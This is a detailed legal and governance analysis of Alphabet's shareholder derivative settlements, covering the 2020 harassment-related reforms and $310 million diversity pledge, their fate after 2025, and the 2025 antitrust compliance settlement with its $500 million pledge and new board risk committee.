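Google also agreed to formalise its procedure for making sure that people who decide on pay, promotion or severance know about an employee's misconduct. This term deals more directly with how the payment came about. The special litigation committee found no evidence that management had hidden anything, but conceded that the compensation committee should ideally have known more about the Rubin investigation when it made its decisions.

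The agreement also restricted changes to 10b5-1 plans, which executives use to schedule sales of company stock in advance and avoid accusations of insider trading. Employees could not change their plans after the company told them they were under investigation for sexual misconduct or retaliation, after someone sued them over such conduct, or after investigators upheld an allegation and recommended dismissal.

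This restriction addressed two suits that shareholders filed in early 2020 over David Drummond, the chief legal officer. The shareholders said he sold $222 million of stock in the three months before he retired that January, while under investigation over his relationships at work. The special litigation committee noted that he last changed his selling plan on August 19, 2019, nine days before the fuller allegations against him became public and before the committee began investigating them. If that chronology is right, the restriction would probably not have prevented the sales.

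The main gain on arbitration went to employees of Alphabet's smaller subsidiaries, known as Other Bets, who could now take harassment, discrimination and retaliation claims to court, as Google's employees already could. Google would ask the suppliers of its contract staff to review their arbitration policies. It would also keep limiting confidentiality clauses in harassment and retaliation settlements, so that people who complained could talk about what happened to them, but it only had to encourage the Other Bets to do the same.

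Many of the remaining promises concerned daily personnel work. Google would set up one committee to review proposed punishments in certain cases and another to make the final decision, and it would hold senior leaders to a higher standard. Human resources staff would check in with complainants every six months for two years after an investigation to see whether they had faced retaliation.

### The advisory council

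Alphabet also agreed to set up a Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Advisory Council to oversee these reforms. The company and the lead shareholders' lawyers jointly chose its three outside members: Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge; Grace Speights, an employment lawyer; and Fred Alvarez, a former member of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The inside members were Google's chief diversity officer and two senior executives. Sundar Pichai joined them for the first year, so insiders initially outnumbered outsiders four to three.

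The council would meet at least quarterly, and the outside members could also meet alone. The council could hire its own lawyers and consultants at Alphabet's expense. For the first three years, it would send quarterly written reports to the chief executive and the compensation committee. The reports would record its recommendations, management's responses and any serious disagreement among members. If an outside member left, the remaining outside members would propose three candidates, and the compensation committee would choose one or ask for more names.

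Cohen Milstein's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion* (2020) presented the council as one of the settlement's most important features. The council gave people from outside the company regular access to a board committee and to internal data, which is more than most shareholders get. But the data were aggregated, and management could reject the council's advice as long as the reports recorded management's response. Only the chief diversity officer's annual update, in Google's diversity report, had to be public.

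### The $310 million pledge

Alphabet promised to "cause to be spent" $310 million on its own programmes over up to ten years, starting with the first full financial year after the settlement took effect. Neither Alphabet nor its shareholders received any damages. The settlement terms did not require the directors to pay anything or Rubin or Singhal to return anything.

The money could go to four purposes:

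- widening the pool of people who train for technical jobs, especially from underrepresented groups;
- hiring, promoting and keeping employees from those groups;
- making workplaces respectful and inclusive;
- helping people from those groups succeed in business and the digital economy, including by sponsoring events and providing digital tools.

The last category reaches well beyond Alphabet's own workforce and has little to do with executives who harass their staff.

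Spread evenly over ten years, the $310 million pledge is $31 million a year. Alphabet's revenue in 2020 was about $182.5 billion, so the annual sum was roughly 0.017% of that year's revenue, and the whole pledge equalled about 15 hours of it.

The pledge was also worth less than its face value because Alphabet could spread it over a decade, as The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability and insurance, pointed out. At a discount rate of 5%, ten equal year-end payments would be worth about $239 million at the start. If Alphabet spent everything in the tenth year, which the agreement did not forbid, the pledge would be worth about $190 million.

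The D&O Diary still ranked the settlement as the largest derivative settlement ever by nominal value, ahead of a $286 million settlement involving the property company VEREIT. It also raised the possibility that "cause to be spent" meant some of the money would come from outside Alphabet. A simpler explanation is that Alphabet is a holding company and its subsidiary Google would do most of the spending.

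A more serious weakness is that the agreement did not state what Google already spent on such programmes or require the $310 million to come on top of that. If Google was already spending $31 million a year on the four purposes, Alphabet could keep the pledge without spending any more. Shareholders would struggle to find out whether this had happened, because the public diversity report had to contain only a "high-level summary statement" of how the company had used the money. The chief diversity officer would give a fuller account of past and planned spending to the compensation committee and the advisory council each year.

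### Expiry, modification and release

Alphabet had to put most of the reforms in place within twelve months of the settlement's effective date and keep them for at least five years from that date. A reform that took the full twelve months to introduce might therefore run for only four years. The advisory council also had to last at least five years, but the spending could take ten, so the council might disband halfway through the programme it was supposed to be kept informed about.

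The settlement took effect only after the judge had approved it, every related suit had ended and the time for appeals had run out. That probably put the effective date in 2021, the first year of spending in 2022 and the end of the five-year minimum in 2026.

The board could also modify a term before it expired if it decided in good faith that the term was against the company's best interests. It first had to take advice from outside lawyers and write down its reasons, and the change had to be "reasonably narrowly tailored" and consistent with the settlement's purposes. Alphabet then had to notify the shareholders' lawyers and wait at least 30 days, but it did not need their consent or the court's. This power covered everything Alphabet had promised, including the council and the $310 million. Any law that conflicted with a term would override that term.

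Such a clause is defensible because directors owe their duties to the company, and a promise that seemed sensible in 2020 could become harmful later. The defendants also stated that the board knew of nothing at the time that would require a change. But the clause let the board, which the shareholders had accused of bad faith, decide first whether to weaken the reforms. The California court kept the power to enforce the agreement, so a shareholder who had joined it could challenge a modification there. To win, that shareholder would probably have to show that the directors had skipped a step, cut more than they needed to or acted in bad faith.

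In return, Alphabet and any shareholder suing on its behalf released the defendants from every claim that anyone had made or could have made from the facts in the complaints, including claims nobody yet knew about. The release covered Rubin, Singhal and Drummond as well as the directors, and extended to the Google+ bug. It did not cover separate class actions by investors and by Google+ users, or anything the defendants did after the effective date. It therefore does not protect directors from a suit over how they have overseen AI since then.

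### What the shareholders gave up

The lead shareholders' lawyers estimated that Alphabet could realistically have recovered $50 million to $65 million on the sexual misconduct claims. The two exit packages totaled $135 million, but Singhal forfeited $30 million of his by joining Uber, a competitor, so Alphabet paid $105 million. The estimate is 48% to 62% of that amount. The defendants would have argued that the two men's promises not to work for rivals were worth much or all of the $105 million.

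The lawyers estimated that their best argument for damages over Google+ would support another $7.5 million, the cost of settling a class action by users. Regulators had closed their inquiries into the bug without imposing fines, and a court had dismissed an investors' suit about it.

Even the lower figure assumed the case would get past several obstacles. According to Bottini and Reiser, only one derivative suit over sexual misconduct and a board's role in concealing it had ever survived a challenge on demand futility. The special litigation committee could still have asked the court to end the case. Bill Campbell and compensation committee member Paul Otellini, who were both involved in the exit packages, had died, so it would be harder to establish what the committee had known about Rubin.

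The estimate came from lawyers who were asking a judge to approve their own settlement, so they had a reason to keep it low. The defendants also wanted the settlement and had no reason to argue for a higher estimate. Still, $105 million was a natural ceiling for any claim to recover the payouts themselves, and the legal risks were real. A fairer objection is that the settlement recovered none of that money. The shareholders could in principle have sought a smaller payment from the directors' insurers alongside the governance reforms.

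### Approval and the lawyers' fees

Judge Brian Walsh of Santa Clara County Superior Court gave the settlement preliminary approval on October 22, 2020, with no opposition. He wrote in his order that the shareholders' path to taking control of the case away from the board and its committee was "difficult and uncertain". He also thought that fighting over such claims in public might do Alphabet more harm than good. He believed that preventing further misconduct would be worth more to the company than any money it was likely to win, and that the reforms looked well designed to prevent it.

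That reasoning depends on the reforms working. Walsh did not yet have an independent estimate of their value, and he told the shareholders' lawyers to supply an expert's opinion before the final hearing. The $310 million is also not directly comparable to the $50 million to $65 million, because Alphabet had to pay for the programmes but would have received damages.

Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Actions* (2020) addressed anyone who held Alphabet stock on August 20. Walsh required the parties to publish the notice by October 26 and set November 16 as the deadline for written objections, which left other shareholders only three weeks to respond.

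He gave final approval on November 30, 2020. According to *In re Alphabet Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page on the law firm Cohen Milstein's website, he called the settlement "groundbreaking" and "extremely valuable" at the hearing.

The two sides negotiated fees only after signing the agreement, which reduced the risk that the shareholders' lawyers would accept weaker terms in exchange for higher pay. With the help of a second retired judge, Layn Phillips, the defendants agreed not to oppose a request for up to $29 million in fees and expenses for all the shareholders' lawyers except those in the Delaware suit. The lead lawyers justified their request as a share of the settlement's value, in which they included the whole $310 million spending pledge. This made the fee look modest, because $29 million is 9% of $310 million but about half of the damages the lawyers thought realistic.

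The $29 million was a ceiling on the lawyers' fee, and Walsh was not bound to award it. He cited an earlier California case in which a court had cut the fee to $150,000 because the governance reforms were worth little. He thought Alphabet's reforms could support a substantial fee, but he wanted to compare the request with the lawyers' hours and normal rates. His final approval of the settlement left the fee open. Renne Public Law Group, the firm of two of the negotiators, reported that he would consider it at a separate hearing on February 4, 2021.

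The Delaware lawyers applied to their own court for fees, and a vice chancellor there approved $11.3 million on December 23, 2020 (Montgomery, 2020, *Google Class Deal In Chancery Muddled By Benefit Math*). Under the settlement, this came on top of whatever Walsh awarded, so the lawyers could receive up to $40.3 million in total, or between 62% and 81% of the damages that the lead lawyers thought Alphabet could realistically have won on the misconduct claims. Alphabet agreed to have the defendants' insurers pay the fees above the uninsured portion, where the policies allowed.

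## What became of the 2020 commitments

Google says it introduced the settlement's workplace reforms roughly on schedule. What happened to the advisory council and the $310 million is harder to establish, because Alphabet never had to publish much about either. In February 2025, about a year before most of the promises could expire, Google dropped its diversity hiring targets and began reviewing its other diversity programmes.

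### When the five years ended

The reforms and the advisory council had to last at least five years from the settlement's effective date, which was probably around February 2021. Judge Walsh gave final approval on November 30, 2020. In California, the losing side normally has 60 days to appeal after receiving notice of a judgment, or 180 days from the judgment if nobody serves notice. If the court entered judgment promptly and nobody appealed, the approval became final between late January and late May 2021.

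The related suits also had to end. The *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* required the Delaware lawyers to request dismissal of their case when they applied for fees. The Delaware court approved those fees on December 23, 2020.

Google's timetable suggests the same period. The company had twelve months from the effective date to put the reforms in place, and it finished in February 2022. The timetable is only a rough guide, because the parties could agree to extend deadlines without asking the court.

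Based on these dates, the five-year minimum ended between late January and late May 2026, and Alphabet has since been free to drop most of the terms. The pledge to spend $310 million lasts longer. Its ten-year period runs from 2022 to the end of 2031, since Alphabet's financial year is the calendar year.

### The workplace reforms

Google (2022) stated in its diversity report for that year that more than 50 workplace commitments had taken effect by the first quarter of 2022, "subject to local laws and requirements". They included mandatory limits on pay, promotion and severance for people who had committed serious misconduct. Alphabet had also extended its limits on forced arbitration to its smaller subsidiaries, as promised.

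A year later, Google (2023) reported that it had reviewed the changes in detail to check that they were working as intended. It said it had also carried out the annual review of its harassment and retaliation programme that the settlement required, and planned further updates to training and investigations, which it did not describe. Its account of the commitments gave no figures on complaints, punishments or severance. Shareholders could therefore learn that Google had adopted the rules, but not whether it had ever applied them to a senior executive.

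Alphabet had also promised to review its committees' membership, but the board has changed slowly. Of the ten directors that Alphabet (2026) nominated for election in June 2026, eight had been defendants in the 2020 settlement. They included John Doerr and Ram Shriram, who sat on the committee that approved Andy Rubin's exit package. Renominating them did not breach the agreement, which did not require any director to leave.

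### The advisory council

The council began work. For its "inaugural year," Google listed the seven members named in the settlement, and it credited the council with guiding the February 2022 changes. The three outside members were still serving when Google published its 2023 report. By then the council had helped Google reconsider the five principles behind the reforms, and Google had decided to keep them.

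Its membership did change in one respect. Sundar Pichai's departure, due after the first year, would have left three insiders and three outsiders. But in 2023 Google also listed Fiona Cicconi, its chief people officer, as a member, so the insiders kept their four-to-three majority. The agreement required every existing member, including the outsiders, to consent if Alphabet treated Cicconi as an additional member, but only the board's compensation committee had to approve if Alphabet treated her as Pichai's replacement.

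The council's reports were internal, and the public got only a short passage in Google's diversity report. In 2022 and 2023, that passage did not cover how often the council had met, what it had recommended or whether management had rejected any of its advice.

The next year's report (Google, 2024) again had a chapter on workplace commitments, so the council may well still have been active then. Whether the council exists today is unclear.

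### The $310 million

Google was due to make its first public statement about the $310 million in its 2023 diversity report, which covered 2022. In that report, Google described dozens of programmes that fit the pledge's four purposes but did not mention the sum or give a running total. The web summary of Google's *2024 Diversity Annual Report* (2024) does not mention the sum either.

Google could argue that describing the programmes was enough, since the agreement required only a summary, without amounts. Even on that generous reading, nobody outside the company could tell which programmes counted towards the pledge.

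The pledge averages $31 million a year, and Google's existing programmes might have covered much of it anyway. In 2022 the company committed $20 million to computer science education in the United States, bringing its commitments in that field since 2004 to more than $240 million, or roughly $13 million a year. It had also given Black and Latino startup founders more than $34 million since 2020.

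Google's purchasing shows how loosely the terms could be read. In 2022 it spent $2.8 billion with suppliers it classed as diverse-owned. The fourth purpose of the pledge was to help underrepresented groups succeed "with their businesses", and buying from those businesses arguably does that. If Google counted these purchases, which it needed to make anyway, it spent nine times the ten-year pledge in that year alone. Google did not present the purchases as part of the pledge, but the agreement did not clearly exclude them.

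Spending at an even pace, Alphabet would have spent $155 million by the end of 2026, but it was free to leave most of the spending until later. The chief diversity officer's annual reports to the compensation committee should contain a precise figure, and a shareholder might be able to obtain them through an inspection demand.

### The retreat of February 2025

On February 5, 2025, Google told its staff that it would no longer have "aspirational goals" for hiring and promoting people from underrepresented groups, according to The Star's *Google unwinds employee diversity goals, citing Trump’s DEI orders* (2025). Cicconi, whom Google had listed as a member of the advisory council two years earlier, made the announcement.

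Cicconi wrote that "because we are a federal contractor," Google was evaluating which changes it had to make to comply with recent court decisions and President Trump's executive orders. MediaPost's *Google Drops Equitable Hiring Initiatives* quotes this passage and adds that Google would keep its employee resource groups. B&T's *Google Axes DEI Hiring Targets* reports that the company was also deciding whether to keep publishing its diversity report and was reviewing related grants, training and other initiatives. The 2024 diversity report appears to be the latest.

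Alphabet filed its annual report with the US securities regulator on the same day. The report left out a sentence about making diversity, equity and inclusion "part of everything we do". That sentence had appeared in the company's filings from 2021 to 2024. A spokesperson said the company had removed it to reflect its review, Shepparton News reported.

The hiring targets that Google later dropped were not part of the shareholders' settlement. The parties agreed on the settlement's main terms in April 2020, and Google set the targets after the police killing of George Floyd that May. The best-known target was to raise the share of leaders from underrepresented groups by 30% by 2025, and Google reported that it had met this goal in 2022.

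The wider review did overlap with the settlement. Part of the $310 million was for hiring and promoting people from underrepresented groups, and two less prominent terms also concerned recruitment. The board's nominating committee had promised to keep considering director candidates who included "underrepresented people of color and different genders". Google had promised to keep including underrepresented candidates in its first discussions with hiring managers about senior openings. If Google stopped publishing its diversity report, the public would lose the only regular update the agreement provided on the council and the money.

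### Whether Alphabet changed the terms formally

Alphabet did not need a board vote or any notice to drop a term that conflicted with the law. To change any other term, the board had to use the modification clause and notify the shareholders' lawyers.

Which rule applied in 2025 depends on the executive orders' terms. The Nightly's *Google dumps diversity goals as US President Donald Trump shakes up DEI* reported that, to receive government contracts, companies had to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that violated federal anti-discrimination law. A false certification could expose a company to heavy penalties for defrauding the government.

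That threat is serious, but it applies to programmes that are already illegal. A grant or job open only to certain racial groups is an obvious risk. It is much harder to see how an advisory council on harassment, a computer science class open to everyone or a published summary of spending would break the law. Alphabet would probably have needed to use the modification clause to drop terms like those before 2026.

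It is unclear whether the board used that clause, whether the shareholders' lawyers received notice, or whether anyone went back to court. The lack of public reports is weak evidence on the first two points, because the board could have changed a term without the judge or other shareholders hearing of it. A request to enforce the settlement, however, would leave a record at the Santa Clara court.

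A shareholder who joined the settlement may still be able to make such a request. Under the agreement, a party does not give up its rights by failing to act on a breach, and California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract. But the five-year terms have ended, so a judge would have little left to enforce apart from the spending pledge.

### Weak enforcement or lawful adaptation

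Alphabet has a good defence of what it did in February 2025. It had government contracts to protect, and the shareholders had agreed in 2020 that the terms would give way to changes in the law. A board that ignored an explicit warning to federal contractors could have faced a derivative suit for doing so. Google announced a review, not the cancellation of everything under review, and the targets it dropped immediately were ones it had set itself.

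Critics can reply that the review went further than the law required. Congress had not changed the anti-discrimination statutes, and no order stopped Google from telling shareholders how it was spending the money it had promised. The timing also helped Alphabet, because most of the terms had about a year left and a legal challenge to enforce them might have taken longer than that.

Dropping the hiring targets looks like lawful adaptation. The $310 million is stronger evidence of weak enforcement, because Google already omitted the sum from its diversity report in 2023, when it was still enthusiastically promoting its diversity work and faced no pressure from Washington to stop.

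The settlement left nobody outside Alphabet with both the information and the incentive to check whether the company kept its commitments. It did not require Alphabet to report on its compliance to the court or the shareholders' lawyers. The lawyers had to return or destroy the company's internal documents within 60 days of the effective date, although they could keep court filings and their own notes. Alphabet had to pay their fees within 30 days of the court's approval, so their pay did not depend on whether the reforms lasted. The council's outside members saw more, but they reported to the people they were supposed to advise.

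### Which terms were built to last

Some terms were more likely to last because Alphabet promised to write them into the charters of its board's audit, compensation and nominating committees. Alphabet publishes these charters, and the board would have to vote to change them back, so shareholders could notice a reversal. The new reporting lines and scheduled meetings also gave particular people ongoing duties.

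The subject matter of these terms also protected them. Most concern harassment, privacy and legal compliance, and the executive orders gave Alphabet no reason to weaken its oversight of those areas. Sexual harassment at work, for example, is still illegal. A charter alone offers limited protection, since the promise about director candidates covered a board committee's practice and was still exposed to the change in the law.

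The council and the spending pledge depended much more on Google's diversity programme. The chief diversity officer sat on the council, tracked the money and wrote the public update in the diversity report. These arrangements could all weaken if the company lost interest in the programme, and after February 2025 shareholders had good reason to think it had. The pledge binds Alphabet until the end of 2031, unless the board modifies it or Alphabet has already spent the money. After the council's guaranteed term ended in 2026, only the compensation committee was certain to receive a yearly account of the spending.

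## Google's settlements over pharmacy advertising and antitrust compliance

Google settled a derivative suit with a spending pledge before 2020, and Alphabet did so again in 2025. The 2025 case is more informative because the judge asked how much of the promised money Alphabet would have spent anyway.

### Pharmacy advertising

In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million to the US government for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise to American customers, who then imported prescription drugs illegally. The sum covered Google's revenue from the advertisements and the pharmacies' revenue from American buyers. Google acknowledged that it had helped some pharmacies improve their advertisements. According to the Justice Department, Google had known since 2003 that such shipments were generally illegal.

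Shareholders soon sued Google's directors to recover the loss for the company. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, Hamilton let a derivative complaint by the City of Orlando Police Pension Fund proceed after a hearing in July 2013. The complaint appears to be part of this litigation. If so, the pharmacy suit survived a motion to dismiss, a test that neither the harassment suits nor the later antitrust suits faced.

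In a 2014 settlement, Google promised to spend at least $50 million a year for five years, a total of $250 million, on an internal programme against rogue online pharmacies. The shareholders' lawyers sought $9.9 million in fees, about 4% of the pledge. Google already employed people to keep illegal advertisements off its services, so the size of the pledge does not show how much of the work was new.

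### The suits of December 2021

On December 3, 2021, two public pension funds filed derivative suits in federal court in northern California over Google's alleged antitrust violations. The funds were the Police and Fire Retirement System of the City of Detroit and the Bucks County Employees' Retirement System in Pennsylvania. The court combined the cases five days later. The law firm Scott+Scott represented both funds, and had also represented the Irving firefighters' fund in the harassment litigation.

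The defendants were Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Sundar Pichai, Eric Schmidt and eight other current or former directors. The funds accused all twelve of breaching their duties as directors, and accused Page, Brin, Pichai and Schmidt of also breaching their duties as officers. They sued Page, Brin and Schmidt as controlling shareholders as well. (Chancellor McCormick later held, in the eXp case, that controlling shareholders owe no duty of oversight.) The complaint also alleged unjust enrichment and corporate waste.

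In April 2022 the court paused the case at both sides' request to await the outcome of the government and private antitrust cases against Google. It kept extending the pause until the parties settled three years later. The directors maintained throughout that the funds could not show demand futility, but no judge ruled on that argument.

During the pause, Alphabet gave the funds' lawyers evidence to use in settlement talks. According to Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), the evidence included 1.1 million pages that Google had produced to the Texas attorney general, depositions from the antitrust cases and more than 52,000 pages of trial exhibits. The lawyers had already obtained board papers on antitrust investigations through inspection demands before suing.

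### The alleged red flags

The funds alleged that for more than a decade Alphabet's directors watched antitrust problems grow without creating a system to deal with them. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) lists investigations and enforcement actions by the Justice Department, state attorneys general, the House of Representatives and foreign regulators. The European Commission alone fined Google more than €8 billion between 2017 and 2019.

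The conduct behind these cases fell into three areas:

- **Search.** Google paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default, which kept rivals from reaching users.
- **Advertising technology.** Google ran tools for advertisers, tools for the websites selling space, and the exchange where the two sides traded. One of its own executives compared this to "if Goldman or Citibank owned the NYSE".
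- **Apps.** Google made developers who sold through its Play store use its billing system and pay it a commission of 30%.

Patrick Coughlin, the funds' lead trial lawyer, later told the court that the board's minutes contained warnings, including European complaints about exclusive search contracts, but that he saw no sign the directors had responded.

This claim fell under the second branch of the oversight test. It was strong in one respect, because antitrust violations break the law and the directors could not dismiss the losses as ordinary business risk. Scott+Scott quoted a 2011 Delaware opinion about the mining company Massey Energy: "Delaware does not charter law breakers." Under that opinion, directors who knowingly let a company break the law are disloyal even if the company profits.

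The funds' difficulty was proving that directors had acted "knowingly". When they sued, no American court had found these practices illegal. Google's lawyers were defending all of them, and directors who believed that defence would hardly have been acting in bad faith. An investigation warns a board that conduct may be unlawful but does not establish that it is. The pause helped the funds, because Google lost the Play store case to a jury in December 2023, the search case in August 2024 and most of the advertising technology case in April 2025. Those losses established what Google had done, but the funds would still have had to prove what each director believed at the time.

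Scott+Scott acknowledged that most oversight claims fail on demand futility, that a special litigation committee might have asked the court to end the case, and that even a win at trial would probably have brought damages rather than reform. It called the idea that a court could order a company to reorganise its compliance work after a trial "an untested proposition". Shareholders who want new committees and reporting lines therefore have to get them by agreement.

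### The terms of May 2025

Layn Phillips, the retired judge who had helped settle the fees in 2020, mediated the talks. The sides met for full days in December 2022, February 2024 and September 2024. In February 2025 they asked Phillips to propose a figure for compliance spending, and both accepted his figure on March 5. On May 30 they signed the full agreement, which did not require any defendant to pay Alphabet.

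Alphabet promised a new board committee and agreed to maintain two management bodies beneath it:

| Body | Members | Work | Reports to | Minimum meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Independent directors | Oversees legal and regulatory risks and compliance | Full board | Four a year |
| Trust and Compliance Council | Senior vice presidents, several of whom report to the chief executive | Discusses high and critical risks, recommends priorities and resources | Risk and Compliance Committee | Four a year |
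| Trust and Compliance Steering Committee | Vice presidents from Google's products and central functions | Coordinates compliance projects and passes problems upwards | Trust and Compliance Council | Six a year |

The board committee took over work that the 2020 settlement had given to the Audit and Compliance Committee, which was renamed the Audit Committee. Coughlin argued that the combined committee had focused mostly, and rightly, on the company's accounts and had not properly examined matters such as privacy or new European competition rules. His explanation reflects badly on the earlier reform, because Alphabet had promised in 2020 to hold four extra committee meetings a year on such subjects.

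Below these bodies, Alphabet agreed to run a central compliance function for Google, based on an existing project, RegReady (regulatory readiness). Its specialists would identify new legal obligations, work with engineers and product managers to meet them, and test whether the controls worked. The design had to take account of the Justice Department's guidance on evaluating compliance programmes. Previously, each product area, such as YouTube, had largely handled its own compliance. The funds' lawyers blamed that arrangement for many of the violations. They said decisions that made commercial sense to one division went ahead without anyone senior asking whether they were legal.

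Google also promised to preserve the internal chat messages of employees under a legal hold, an instruction to keep evidence for a lawsuit. At least three federal courts had criticized its old practice of leaving this to each employee.

Alphabet had twelve months from final approval to put these measures in place, and it must keep most of them for at least four years after that approval, until autumn 2029 at the earliest. It must also spend at least $500 million on its "global compliance efforts" within ten years of the settlement taking effect.

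As in 2020, the board can modify terms it decides in good faith are against the company's interests, if it follows the same procedure. But the clause covers only the paragraphs on the compliance function and the board committee, not those on the management bodies, the $500 million and chat messages. Read literally, it lets the directors weaken their own committee without the shareholders' consent, but not reduce the $500 million. The parties may not have intended this. Another clause cites the wrong paragraph for an exception to the normal rule on amendments, which suggests that someone renumbered the draft. If Alphabet wanted to cut the spending, the two sides could dispute whether the clause allows it.

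In return, the funds released the directors from all claims based on the facts in any complaint filed in the case. The last complaint, filed on May 30, 2025, the same day as the settlement, added material on artificial intelligence. The funds' lawyers were concerned that Google might use its hold on search and phones to push its own AI products. The release therefore probably bars claims over that conduct up to the settlement's effective date. A claim about the safety of Google's AI would rest on different facts, and the release excludes anything the directors do after the effective date.

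### How much of the $500 million was new

On June 18, 2025, Rita Lin, the federal judge who had taken over the case in 2023, sent the two sides six questions in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (Lin, 2025). She had noticed that Alphabet was promising to spend a total of $500 million, not an additional $500 million, and asked what it had expected to spend over the next ten years without the settlement.

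Alphabet did not give a figure. It said in its *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that it did not track all its compliance spending centrally, and called any division between new spending and spending that would have happened anyway "purely speculative". The company argued that the pledge was valuable because it turned discretionary spending into a guaranteed minimum. It would also set up a way to track the money from then on.

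The next day, Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2025) that it "strains credulity" that Alphabet had agreed to the minimum without any estimate of its current spending. She wanted annual figures for the past five years and asked how long Alphabet would need to provide them in a sworn statement.

*Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers the July 8 hearing. Lin began by telling the lawyers that Alphabet's answer had "set off a lot of alarm bells". She said that if she had given her teenage son a $20 allowance for ten years and then promised him at least $15, he would not think much of the promise.

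Boris Feldman, Alphabet's lawyer, now had figures showing that the company had spent $11 million on RegReady in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. He expected the 2025 figure to be higher. These sums covered designing and introducing the central system and some of the compliance work. They excluded much other compliance spending, such as the cost of staff who guard against money laundering through Google's payment service.

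Even this partial figure makes the pledge look modest. Spread over ten years, $500 million is $50 million a year, and Alphabet was already spending $78 million on RegReady alone in 2024. At that rate, it would pass $500 million in under six and a half years. It could cut RegReady by more than a third and still meet the pledge. Because the pledge covers all of Alphabet's global compliance efforts, the company's existing spending on them was higher than $78 million, and the pledge constrained it even less.

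Feldman preferred to describe the sum as a "half billion dollar bolus" rather than as $50 million a year. The aim was to ensure that nobody could later blame a lack of money for failing to carry out the reforms. He expected Alphabet to spend it much faster than the agreement required, but said this was not a promise. He cited the $310 million pledge of 2020 as a precedent, saying a colleague inside the company had told him that morning that Alphabet had nearly met it in five years instead of ten. This is the best public evidence of what became of the earlier pledge, but it is second-hand and does not show how much of that money was new.

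Lin told Feldman that Alphabet already spent a lot on compliance, probably far more than $500 million over any ten years. She concluded that the pledge only protected funding for one part of that work, and that the real achievement was the board committee. Feldman replied that she had "articulated it brilliantly". Coughlin insisted that Alphabet had not simply offered what it already planned to spend, but he too called the funding secondary to the committee.

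The guarantee has some value because companies cut compliance budgets when regulators lose interest or profits fall, and a binding minimum limits how far Alphabet could cut. But the minimum is well below current spending, so it is closer to insurance against a collapse in the budget than to half a billion dollars of new work. Feldman explained that the parties deliberately left the board free to decide how to use the money, and that within two years most of it might go towards complying with European AI regulation. Alphabet would have to pay for that compliance anyway.

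Lin dropped her request for a sworn statement after both sides agreed that the committee was the main benefit. But she required them to post the transcript online for shareholders so that nobody would mistake the settlement for a large new spending commitment. She gave preliminary approval the same day.

In their August motion for final approval, the shareholders' lawyers at Scott+Scott nevertheless emphasized the money again, describing $500 million as "nearly four times" what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. The multiple is correct, as Alphabet spent $129 million in those years, but it compares ten years of spending with three, and Alphabet was still building the programme throughout those three. The lawyers also claimed that the pledge "far exceeds" Alphabet's historical compliance spending, which is hard to reconcile with what Feldman and Lin had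 agreed in July.

### What the suit changed

Lin also doubted that the lawsuit had caused most of the reforms. Alphabet had started RegReady in about 2022 and had created the two management bodies after the funds sued but before the settlement. It had also already changed its chat policy. She thought government investigations of Google around the world were the more likely cause, and that they would probably also have given Alphabet enough reason to continue the reforms.

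Alphabet conceded in writing that it might have adopted some of the measures anyway. Feldman responded that if judges give shareholders no credit for changes a company makes during negotiations, the shareholders' lawyers will tell the company to wait until the deal is signed. He also argued that Alphabet had designed the reforms with a settlement in mind, and that the funds' first list of demands ran to 21 single-spaced pages.

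His point about incentives is reasonable and supports giving lawyers credit, but it does not show what Alphabet would have done without them. Alphabet had strong reasons to centralise its compliance work because it faced antitrust trials in three American courts, new European laws and multibillion-euro fines.

The evidence that the lawsuit produced the board committee is much stronger. Feldman called the committee "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and said he did not believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it. He had an interest in persuading Lin to approve the deal, but other evidence supports him. The committee did not exist when the parties settled. Phillips, the mediator, said negotiating it took more than a year, and Feldman and Coughlin both described it as a bigger fight than the money.

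A company worth trillions of dollars can easily afford to promise $50 million a year, but a committee, which Alphabet resisted, puts named directors in charge of a subject and produces minutes that a shareholder could later use against them. Coughlin suspected that technology companies avoided such committees because particular directors could then be held responsible for what they were told.

The complaint accused the directors of ignoring warnings because insiders controlled the board, so Lin also asked how sending them more warnings through the committee would help. Scott+Scott's *Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) gave a thin answer. The lawyers expected "direct and regular oversight" to help the board engage with red flags in future, and cited a case in which a court had found value in a similar committee at the drug company Pfizer.

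Coughlin made a stronger argument at the hearing, where he said that, besides the red flags in the minutes, many problems should have reached the board and never did. Lin found this persuasive, and she liked that the management council would consist of people with direct access to the chief executive. But the same facts that justify the committee weaken the funds' original claim of bad faith, because directors did not consciously ignore problems they never heard about. The settlement also did not reduce the founders' control over who sits on the board.

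Evan Epstein, a governance expert hired by the shareholders' lawyers, cited a survey of 150 large Silicon Valley companies in which only one had a separate compliance committee. Fewer than 7% of S&P 500 companies had one, mostly in heavily regulated industries. Epstein thought Alphabet might set an example for the rest of the technology sector. *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, a Bloomberg Law commentary, was more guarded. The commentator had found a separate risk committee valuable in practice, partly because it did not have to compete with finance for time, but warned that too many committees can overlap and "stretch board members thin".

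### Final approval and the fee

Lin gave the settlement final approval on September 30, 2025. Alphabet supported approval and, in its *Defendants' Response to Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), took no position on the fee. The shareholders' lawyers had asked for $80 million, including expenses and payments to the two funds. Phillips had proposed that figure after the parties agreed on the reforms, and Alphabet had promised not to oppose it. Lin awarded $37 million, Eslinger (2025) reported in *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*.

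In July she had told the lawyers that she was reluctant to pay them $80 million to read evidence from other people's cases and "ride on the coattails" of that litigation, and that she would probably base the fee on their hours. On September 17 she ordered them to sort those hours into eight categories, the first of which was reviewing documents from other lawsuits.

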